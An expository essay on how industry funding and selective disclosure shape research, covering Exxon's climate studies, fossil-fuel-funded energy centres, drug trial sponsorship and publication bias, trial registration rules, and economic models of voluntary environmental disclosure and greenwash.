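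These documents do not prove the company did the science only for show. A company facing possible limits on its product had good reason to want accurate forecasts, and a 1981 review mentioned that the research was useful for corporate planning. But the forecasts do not seem to have restrained what the company said in public, and the available documents do not show that the company sold less oil because of them. By the decision-change criterion, the research, whatever its quality, did little to reduce risk inside the company.

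The remedy was also unusually expensive. A carmaker that finds a faulty brake can replace it and go on selling cars, but according to the 1982 briefing, dealing with the greenhouse effect "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion". *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) similarly says that no remedy for the problem Exxon discovered would have preserved profits. It also says that the company chose not to disclose its findings, which is too strong given how much its scientists published. Exxon differs in this respect from the social media company Meta, which withheld internal studies.

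The published papers may still have reduced risk by informing other people's decisions. Haroon Kheshgi, who co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications, contributed to the IPCC's 1995 and 2001 reports. But outside scientists had similar results, so governments would probably have had much the same evidence without Exxon. Public acceptance of the science by an oil company was rarer, and Exxon could have provided it in its advertorials.

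### Fossil-fuel money at universities

Oil and gas companies also fund university energy centres, whose reports reach lawmakers and journalists, mostly without peer review. In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) asked whether this funding was related to how the centres write about natural gas. Gas produces less local pollution than coal or oil when burned, and its producers have promoted it as a step towards cleaner energy. But it consists mostly of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines.

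Almond, Du and Papp collected reports from 26 centres in the US, Britain and Canada and extracted 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources. They scored each sentence with VADER, a rule-based program that rates how positive or negative text sounds. Centres that relied heavily on fossil-fuel money wrote more positively about gas than about renewable sources such as wind and hydropower. They were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, the industry's lobby. Centres that depended less on fossil-fuel money were more positive about solar and hydropower than about gas.

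The study classed Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy as fossil-funded. *Comments on Almond et al. Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025) defended the centre. Bordoff works there, and Heal and Almond are also at Columbia. Bordoff and Heal's main complaint is that VADER measures the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. For example, it gives a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." They asked ChatGPT to judge the attitude to gas in 1,556 of the centre's sentences on the subject. ChatGPT rated 24% as positive, compared with 68% for VADER.

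Bordoff and Heal also found that about a third of these "sentences" were scraps of tables, page headers and footnotes. A list of references received the second-highest score for favourability to gas. These serious faults make the scores a poor guide to what any one report argues. It is less clear that they explain the difference between groups of centres. Errors that affected all the reports equally would obscure a real difference rather than create a false one. Bordoff and Heal rescored only their own centre, so their test cannot show whether a better method would still find the gap.

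Their other objections more directly address whether funding caused the favourable writing about gas. The Columbia centre writes about markets and geopolitics, including Russian gas exports to Europe, whereas many of the comparison centres concentrate on climate change, so they would probably describe gas differently even if they all had the same donors. The oil results also count against the funding explanation, because centres with less fossil-fuel money wrote more favourably about oil, although many of the donors earn far more from oil than from gas.

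As with the reviews of passive smoking, even a perfect measure of tone would not show whether donors influence what a centre writes or pick centres that already favour gas. The latter would be another case of industrial selection. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that such selection can build on itself, because the money helps the chosen researchers publish more and rise to senior posts. According to Bordoff and Heal's *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (2025), gifts to the Columbia centre are generally for it to use as it chooses. This reduces donors' control over individual projects, but they could still select a centre for its views without attaching conditions to the money.

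Fossil-fuel funding is also common at Australian universities. The Australia Institute, a think tank critical of the industry, reported in *Fossil-fuelled universities* that 26 of the country's 37 public universities take money from fossil-fuel companies, which help to fund 24 research centres. Its longer report, *Fossil fuel influence on universities* (2025), also covers grants through the coal industry's joint research programme. These counts do not show whether the money changes the research.

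A better test would compare a centre's reports before and after its first large donation, but outsiders rarely have the information needed. Almond, Du and Papp found that many centres disclosed nothing about their funders, and that the size and timing of donations were even harder to trace. The energy centres at Columbia, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named the funders in only 23% of their reports from 2009 to 2020. Almond and his co-authors want universities to publish the amounts and dates of donations and any conditions attached, including whether a donor may review a report before publication.

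## Drug trials: sponsored results and the rules that made them visible

Researchers who want to know whether funding affects results have much better data in medicine than in energy policy. Thousands of drug trials follow similar designs, and most published reports list the funder. For many drugs, the US regulator also holds results that never appeared in a journal. The companies that sell the drugs pay for many of the trials, and doctors use the results to decide whether a drug's benefits are worth its risks.

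### How often sponsored trials favour the sponsor

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of funded studies to reach results or conclusions that suit the funder. The main summary of the medical evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. Lisa Bero, a co-author, had earlier studied the reviews of passive smoking. The review covers 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers included more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

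The table gives the results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means the outcome was 27% more common among company-funded studies than among the others.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
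| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | – |

If half of the independently funded studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the company-funded studies did too. That gap is much smaller than the one Barnes and Bero found in reviews of passive smoking, where authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm. A company's interests and a patient's differ most over side effects, but the evidence on those is too thin to support any conclusion.

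A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, looked at 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for drug trials in general, because successful trials are cited more.

Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the company-funded studies were of lower quality, and found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of, or how selectively they reported outcomes. The company-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. A doctor who used the standard checklists to select trustworthy studies would therefore have kept most of the bias. According to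 Medical Xpress (2017), Bero pointed out that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias.

### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

The checklists mostly cover how researchers carried out a trial, but a sponsor can do a lot to influence the result before the first patient enrols.

One choice in designing a trial is the comparator, the treatment that the other patients receive. A new painkiller is more likely to beat a placebo than the best painkiller already on sale, but doctors can't learn from a placebo trial, even a flawless one, which painkiller to prescribe. The dose matters too. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* cites a study of trials that compared drugs at unequal doses. In most of them, the sponsor's drug had the higher dose. Careful randomisation and blinding do not correct this imbalance.

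Sponsors also choose what to measure. A drug with no effect has about a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on any one outcome. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one of them shows a benefit is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%.

A company that can choose a trial's main outcome after seeing the data has a good chance of finding something to advertise. That chance is usually lower than it would be if the outcomes were independent, because real outcomes tend to move together. A reviewer can detect the switch only by comparing the published article with the original plan, which was rarely public for older trials. If the company never publishes the trial, the reviewer has no article to check.

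Sponsored trials may also produce favourable results without bias, if companies pay mainly to test drugs they already have reason to think are better than the competition. The Cochrane figures can't separate this explanation from bias, but they are evidence against another explanation in *Pitfalls and Safeguards*, that industry research is of poor quality.

Industry funding does not always go with larger reported effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry funding. This may be because companies gain little from inflated animal results, which lead them to pay for human trials that fail. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with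 21 of the 28 others.

### What the regulator knew about antidepressants

Publication bias arises when some results are more likely than others to be published, which distorts the public record. It is hard to measure because researchers would need to know about unpublished trials. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows about many of them. A company seeking approval for a drug must register with the FDA all the trials it intends to use in its application, specify in advance how it will analyse them, and then submit the results, including the raw data.

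Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared these records with journal articles. They identified 74 placebo-controlled trials, with 12,564 patients, of 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. For the older drugs, they used paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. They then searched for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer, finally by certified letter.

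The FDA had judged each trial positive, negative or questionable by the main outcome in the trial's original plan. A questionable trial typically failed on that outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
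| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA had seen 74 trials, of which 38 (51%) were positive.

In the 11 trials whose articles contradicted the FDA, the drug had not shown a significant benefit on the planned main outcome. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

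Turner and colleagues also calculated how much the drugs helped, using Hedges's g, the difference between the average patient on the drug and the average patient on the placebo, in standard deviations. The effect was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the full FDA data, so the published benefit was about a third too large. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%. In the FDA's data on the published trials alone, the effect was 0.37, which suggests that unpublished trials account for roughly 0.06 of the gap and favourable write-ups for the other 0.04.

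The drugs still beat the placebo on average, but doctors were wrong about the size of the benefit, which matters when the benefit is modest and the drug has side effects. The missing trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153, so small size doesn't explain why they were missing.

The study could not establish whether companies never submitted articles on the unpublished trials or journals rejected them. Journal editors also prefer striking results, which a failed antidepressant trial does not usually offer. But editors are less likely to be responsible for the 11 articles that presented a disappointing trial as a success, because whoever wrote those articles had to present the results that way.

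### The 2022 follow-up

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy: Updated comparisons* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA judged half of the trials positive, almost the same share as in the earlier analysis.

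| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative or questionable trials that journals reported as such | 11% | 47% |
| Benefit according to FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Benefit according to journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The 11% is 4 of 37 trials. The 2008 paper's own count was 3 of 36, or 8%.)

All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared as failures and six, including five trials of vilazodone, did not appear at all. The remaining two, both of desvenlafaxine, went into a single article that pooled their data and changed the planned method for handling dropouts. The pooled result was significant, although neither trial had succeeded by its own plan. The individual results began on the fifth page of the results section.

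Reporting had improved, though perhaps by less than the table suggests. Four drugs from a few companies are a small sample, and companies tend to set one publication policy for a whole drug, so the 30 trials don't represent 30 independent decisions about what to publish. The estimate of the remaining exaggeration also depends on which doses are counted. The exaggeration disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs.

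### Industrial selection

The explanations so far involve a sponsor influencing a trial or its publication. Industrial selection, which may also explain the passive-smoking reviews and the energy centres' reports on gas, can bias a field without influencing any researcher. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that it requires only that scientists use different methods and that the field rewards productive scientists.

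In one model, a network of scientists test whether a treatment works and share their results. Each scientist has a preferred method, and some methods tend to make the treatment look better than it is. A company funds scientists whose methods favour its product, which lets them run more experiments, so their results make up a larger share of what other scientists read. When scientists leave the field, newcomers tend to take up the methods of the most productive groups. Eventually most of the field uses the company's preferred method and believes its results, though nobody has altered a result or changed an opinion for money.

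Company funding could quickly spread a research method that makes a drug look better than it is. Suppose one laboratory in five uses such a method, and company money lets each of them publish twice as many papers as each of the others. If each method attracts new scientists in proportion to its papers, the odds that a laboratory uses the favorable method double with every generation of scientists. Those odds start at 1 to 4, so after four generations, four laboratories in five use it.

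Holman and Bruner's historical example concerns heart-rhythm drugs. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm, so it seemed reasonable that suppressing them would save lives. Researchers disagreed about how to test this. Some wanted to find out whether patients on the drugs lived longer, which takes many patients and a long time. Others measured whether the drugs reduced extra beats. These studies were faster, and the drugs did well in them. Companies funded the second group, whose work came to dominate the field.

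The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US government's heart institute funded, finally tested the assumption. According to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?*, the trial gave heart attack survivors one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo. Patients on the drugs were more likely to die. Holman and Bruner cite a 1995 book on the episode whose subtitle puts the deaths from such drugs in the tens of thousands.

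The researchers who counted extra beats could have been sincere, and a rule against fraud or undisclosed payments would not have stopped them. Holman and Bruner also warn that more independent funding can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. Public agencies tend to give grants to scientists with strong publication records, and company money has already improved the records of the scientists who receive it. If public grants raised the favoured laboratories' output in the example above from two papers to three for every one published elsewhere, the method that makes the drug look better would spread to four laboratories in five in fewer than three generations.

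Detecting industrial selection requires looking at the whole field, as with the tobacco industry's spending on indoor air research. One approach Weatherall and colleagues mention is to compare the statistics of different scientists' results and look for those that are consistently out of line. This works best early on, while the field still has enough independent researchers for comparison.

### Registration and the duty to report

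The main remedy for selective publication is registration, which means putting a study and its planned outcomes on the public record before anyone knows the results. The FDA had required something similar for decades, but mostly for its own use. A 1997 law created a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Few companies used it at first.

In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it in advance. The rule took effect in 2005, and registrations rose by 73% in five months that year, as Turner and colleagues note in their 2022 paper. Companies need journal articles to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs, so the rule gave them a strong reason to register their trials.

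The journals' rule did not require anyone to release results. Congress added that requirement for many drug and device trials in 2007, through the FDA Amendments Act. Sponsors generally have a year after a trial's main completion date to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal publishes them, although they can apply for a delay. Phase 1 trials, the earliest in humans, are exempt. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's compliance-tracking website, the law effectively came into force for trials due to report after January 2018.

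Registration makes it harder to hide a trial's existence or swap its main outcome, and compulsory reporting makes it harder to withhold the result. Neither rule prevents a sponsor from choosing a weak comparator or a generous dose, although they make both choices easier to see. The rules also do little about industrial selection, since a company can register every trial it funds and still fund only researchers who count extra heartbeats.

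The antidepressant trials offer a little evidence that registration makes publication more likely. Of the 30 newer trials listed in the follow-up, eight have no registry number, and these include all six unpublished trials. The other 22 all reached a journal in some form, though two did so only through the misleading pooled article. But the unregistered trials may simply have been older, from a time when companies felt freer to leave results unpublished.

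### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that registration changes reported results. It covers 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and costing more than $500,000 a year. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, while all the later ones had.

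| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |

Dividing the trials by date gives the same two groups as dividing them by registration, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Medical care for heart patients had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running the trials. It had a direct role in nearly 80% of the later ones, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge these possibilities and say their study cannot show cause and effect.

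The choice of comparison does not explain why fewer of the later trials succeeded, since they were no more likely to test a treatment against an effective rival instead of a placebo. Less industry involvement is also an unlikely reason, because companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Compared with that rate, the earlier heart trials look unusually successful and the later ones unusually unsuccessful.

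Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome, which supports the case for registration better than the before-and-after comparison does. Without a public record of what they had planned to measure, the researchers could have presented those findings as the main result, and the success rate might then have looked much as it did before 2000. This does not prove that earlier researchers did so, but 23% of the earlier articles did not specify a main outcome, while all the later ones did.

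Disappointing results can be very valuable. One of the later trials, part of the Women's Health Initiative, found that a widely used hormone treatment increased heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic model which estimated that the trial returned about $140 for every dollar spent, because the finding changed how doctors treated women after menopause.

### Compliance and enforcement

Many sponsors still do not post their results. In the newest official figure, announced in April, the FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of trials that were very likely required to report results, and were past their deadline, had none on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March, the agency had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the FDA did not disclose the period its analysis covered or the split between drug and device trials,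 so the figure is hard to compare with earlier ones.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Some surely do, but the 29.6% does not show how many of the missing results are unfavourable, and some of the reminders concerned publicly funded trials. In Al-Faruque (2026), *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, two lawyers who advise sponsors said that sponsors may instead be unaware of the duty to report, or may forget the deadline while they concentrate on publishing in a journal. Economists have a theory about why companies deliberately withhold results, which also applies to environmental reports.

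Companies do better at some other duties, such as the further studies that the FDA asks for when it approves a drug. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) reported research finding that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and published the great majority of the results.

The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for missing results, but it had not fined anyone in the five years before April 2026, according to Al-Faruque. Turner and colleagues (2022) estimated that the government could have collected over $5 billion in fines by then. The agency normally starts by sending a preliminary notice that asks the sponsor to correct the problem voluntarily. If that fails, it can send a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to act. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance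 and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed eight such notices since 2021, two of them to individual doctors and most of the rest to small companies. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (2026) reported two more letters, sent to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026.

UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, examined the first five notices the FDA sent and found that they were highly successful at getting sponsors to comply. This suggests that the agency could raise the reporting rate cheaply, without fining many companies, by sending hundreds of notices a year instead of one or two. European regulators have also started to enforce their own disclosure rules. *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (GMJ News, 2026) reported that campaigners were surprised by how quickly the regulators had moved.

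## Environmental reports: what companies reveal when disclosure is voluntary

US law makes drug companies report many of their trial results, though some ignore the law. Much of what companies publish about their effect on the environment is voluntary disclosure, which no law requires. A company can describe its recycling programme at length and leave out a chemical leak. Economists have argued since the early 1980s that leaving out bad news should not work very well, because outsiders will take silence as a bad sign. Many accounting researchers instead expect the dirtiest companies to publish the most.

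### Why silence should look like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of someone selling a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller is not allowed to lie, but can say nothing or say something true but vague, such as "at least three". If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying so. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six. A seller who expects buyers to reason like this might as well state the exact number.

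Economists call this result unravelling, because the best sellers in any silent group have a reason to disclose, which leaves a worse group behind. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates this with students' grades. Suppose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. The rest average 2.9, so an employer will assume 2.9 for anyone who stays silent, and every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would benefit from revealing their grades. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have a reason to reveal theirs too. This continues until only the worst student, who has nothing to gain, stays silent.

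Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data on a product and can conceal any of them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

If markets worked this way, a law against lying would make mandatory disclosure unnecessary. But the result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and outsiders can easily check what a company discloses, know that it has the information, and draw the right conclusion from silence. Environmental reports often fail to meet several of these conditions. Grossman mentions a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which no patient can verify. A company's statement that it cares deeply about the planet is similarly hard to verify.

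### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens if disclosure has a cost. A company might have to pay an auditor to confirm its figures, or the figures might help its competitors.

Suppose that companies' environmental quality is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and that investors value each company at its quality, as far as they can tell. Disclosing costs c, so a company of quality x ends up with x − c if it discloses. If all companies below some threshold T stay silent, investors will value the silent ones at their average, T/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

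T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.1, companies worth less than 0.2 stay silent and investors value them at 0.1. If it costs 0.3, every company worth less than 0.6 stays silent, including some above average. No company discloses once the cost reaches 0.5. When disclosure is expensive, an outsider who assumes the worst about every silent company is therefore unfair to many of them.

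*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises a later finding by Verrecchia that companies facing a fixed cost of disclosure disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more.

### When outsiders do not know whether a company has results

Managers sometimes withhold information even when releasing it would cost the company almost nothing. Dye (1985) argues in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that they can do this because outsiders may not know whether a company has any results. A company that never tested its groundwater has nothing to report, so one that found contamination can stay silent and pass for a company that never tested.

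The same scale from 0 to 1 shows how much a company can hide. Let p be the chance that a company has results. Companies without results stay silent, and their average quality is 0.5. Companies with results hide anything below a threshold t, and those that do so have an average quality of t/2. Investors can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent company at the average for both groups together:

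[(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t].

A company exactly at the threshold gains nothing by hiding its result, so this average must equal t. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0.

The positive solution is t = s ÷ (1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p. The share of companies that stay silent also equals s.

| Chance that a company has results | Companies hide results below | Share of companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
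|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When only half of companies have results, most silent companies have nothing to report, which makes it easier for the others to hide bad results. When 99% have results, only companies with very bad results gain by hiding them. Investors then undervalue the few companies that have not tested, valuing them at 0.09 although their average quality is 0.5.

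Outsiders can therefore reduce what companies hide, without forcing anyone to disclose a result, if they can find out which companies have done the tests. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows this in a model where some investors learn whether a company has received information. The more likely investors are to learn this, the less the company withholds. Drug trial registration works partly this way, because anyone can see when a registered trial has not reported results.

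These models leave out some reasons companies disclose bad news. Smith cites a 2020 study which found that the models cannot explain how often managers forecast poor earnings. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or fear that investors will sue them for withholding bad news. Both reasons depend on the truth coming out eventually, which is much more likely for a year's profits than for a slow leak into a river.

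### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Compulsory disclosure is meant to stop companies from hiding results, but it can also discourage them from testing, because a company cannot disclose what it never found out. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) conclude that a seller will test a product and disclose the result unless disclosure is compulsory, a finding they call paradoxical.

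The example above helps to explain why. If every company with results must publish them, a silent company has none, so investors value it at 0.5. A company that tests is also worth 0.5 on average, so even a cheap test is a waste of money. If disclosure is voluntary and half of companies have results, investors value a silent company at only 0.414. A company that tests in secret is worth 0.586 on average, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so the test is worth 0.172 to it.

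*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies whose products may injure customers and which differ in how much they must spend to learn the risk. A company that has to disclose its results still gains from testing, because it can set a better price once it knows the risk. But it gains more if it can withhold a bad result, so in the model more companies test when disclosure is voluntary.

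Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be the better system, but they could not find a simple rule for when each one is. When disclosure is voluntary, customers hear more good news about safe products, and some buy a product they would otherwise have avoided. But they do not hear the bad news, so others buy a product they should have refused. Customers also overestimate the danger of products that nobody has tested.

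The answer also depends on who pays for injuries. Under strict liability, a company compensates customers for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then don't need to know the risk, and the two systems work equally well. Under the negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care. Companies in the model therefore take exactly the care that courts demand and never pay, so the original problem remains. The model does not cover harm to people who never bought the product, though environmental harm often falls on them.

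The model also omits the main way research reduces risk, which is by leading companies to change a product's design. Its companies decide how carefully to make a product before they learn how dangerous it is, so a finding can change only the price and the number of buyers. A real company might quietly fix a fault it would never have admitted to. That is another reason not to discourage testing, although someone would still have to check that companies make such repairs.

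Governments can instead require the tests, so that compulsory disclosure no longer discourages companies from running them. Polinsky and Shavell point out that regulators know too little to do this thoroughly. US rules make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test how their products withstand a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

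Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, considered a company that can run a series of tests and choose which ones to report. If outsiders can't see how much research it has done, they will suspect it of leaving out the failures. In the main case, the company does more research than it would if outsiders could see the amount, and then discloses all of it. This leaves the company worse off, but the extra research can benefit everyone else, so forcing companies to disclose their results can do harm. *The Whole Truth* makes a similar argument about drug companies, that a regulator who knows they can suppress bad evidence will want more tests before approving anything.

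Both arguments hold only if outsiders are suspicious and can estimate how many tests to expect. Doctors who read about antidepressants in medical journals were in a much weaker position because many of the unsuccessful trials never appeared there. Henry also identifies cases in which companies do withhold evidence, and these strengthen the argument for compulsory disclosure.

Companies still have some choice about disclosure when the law requires it. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that they weigh the likely penalty for silence against what they gain from it. This may be why some results are missing from ClinicalTrials.gov, since the FDA has rarely threatened anyone with a fine.

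### Do cleaner companies disclose more?

All these models imply that companies with good results are more likely to publish them. Legitimacy theory instead holds that companies publish environmental information to improve how outsiders see their record, so those with a poor record have the most reason to publish. *The relationship between sustainability performance and sustainability disclosure* explains that researchers therefore count more disclosure by poor performers as evidence for legitimacy theory, and more disclosure by good performers as evidence for the economists' theory.

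The reaction to the Exxon Valdez accident fits legitimacy theory well. In March 1989 the tanker hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon had to tell its shareholders about the spill, but other large oil companies also wrote more about the environment. On average, the companies in one study doubled the space they gave the subject in their annual reports (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011, *Greenwash*). The other companies' own records had not suddenly changed, but people were watching the industry more closely. An economist could reply that the spill made investors care more about environmental risk, so disclosure became worthwhile for more companies. It is therefore hard to use the episode to favor one theory over the other.

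A more direct test compares many companies' voluntary reports with their actual pollution. Researchers can do this in the US because factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. Patten (2002), in *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, found that companies with higher toxic releases relative to their sales disclosed more, as legitimacy theory predicts.

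Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, found the reverse, with cleaner companies disclosing more. They studied 191 companies in the five most polluting US industries and looked only at information the companies were free to leave out. They scored this information with a new index that separates hard information an outsider can check, such as the tonnes of a chemical released, from soft claims, such as statements about a company's environmental vision.

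However, Clarkson and colleagues also found patterns, which they call "legitimization", that only legitimacy theory could explain. Companies whose environmental reputation was under threat tended to make soft claims about their commitment. This fits Grossman's argument, which applies only to statements that buyers can check. A heavy polluter can't publish low emissions figures without lying, but it can write as much about its values as a clean company can.

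So each theory may be right about a different part of the same report, and a researcher who counts pages or sentences will mix the two parts. How researchers measure pollution can also affect the answer. A critical review with the same main title as Patten's paper, *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, examines whether inconsistent measures of performance explain the conflicting findings.

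*Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) found that companies with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to have higher toxic releases and to comply less well with environmental law. The study was about how to choose companies for ethical investment funds, and an investor who chose them by the quality of their reporting would have ended up with some of the worse polluters. Large polluters face more pressure to report, and may need better management systems because they have more to manage, so the finding doesn't show that reporting made companies pollute more.

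### A true report can still mislead

Even hard information can mislead if a company chooses which facts to publish. Lyon and Maxwell define "greenwash" as publishing the good parts of an environmental or social record and holding back the bad parts, so that the company looks better than it is. The definition excludes outright lies. In one of their examples, the cruise line Royal Caribbean promoted its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress, but it had installed the equipment on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

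A US government register, created under a 1992 law, let companies voluntarily report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. The rules allowed a company to report on a single successful project without giving its total emissions. Between 1995 and 2003, the electricity companies that took part reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and those that did not take part cut their emissions. Anyone who used the register to find the cleaner companies would have chosen the wrong group.

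Activists try to stop companies from reporting successes while hiding failures by embarrassing those they catch. Lyon and Maxwell modeled the effects of these campaigns. In their model, a company has two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. The company may or may not know each result when it writes its report. It can leave results out but cannot lie. If it reports one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates and may punish the company if it was hiding a failure. The activist does not punish a company for failure itself or for reporting nothing.

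Only a company that knows of one success and one failure then faces a difficult choice. The table shows what each option is worth to that company under Lyon and Maxwell's formulas, with a success worth 1 and a failure worth 0. The company has an even chance of knowing each result. Each figure applies when outsiders expect companies with mixed results to choose that option.

| What the company reports | Clean company (each activity has an 80% chance of success) | Dirty company (30% chance) |
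|---|---|---|
| Both results | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the success, before any penalty | 1.67 | 1.18 |
| Nothing | 1.27 | 0.44 |

Without a penalty, both companies report only the success. A heavy penalty stops this selective reporting. The dirty company reports both results, because outsiders would assume the worst if it said nothing. The clean company says nothing, because outsiders assume that its unreported activities mostly went well. The activist's penalty eliminates greenwash, but the public learns less about the clean company than it would without the penalty.

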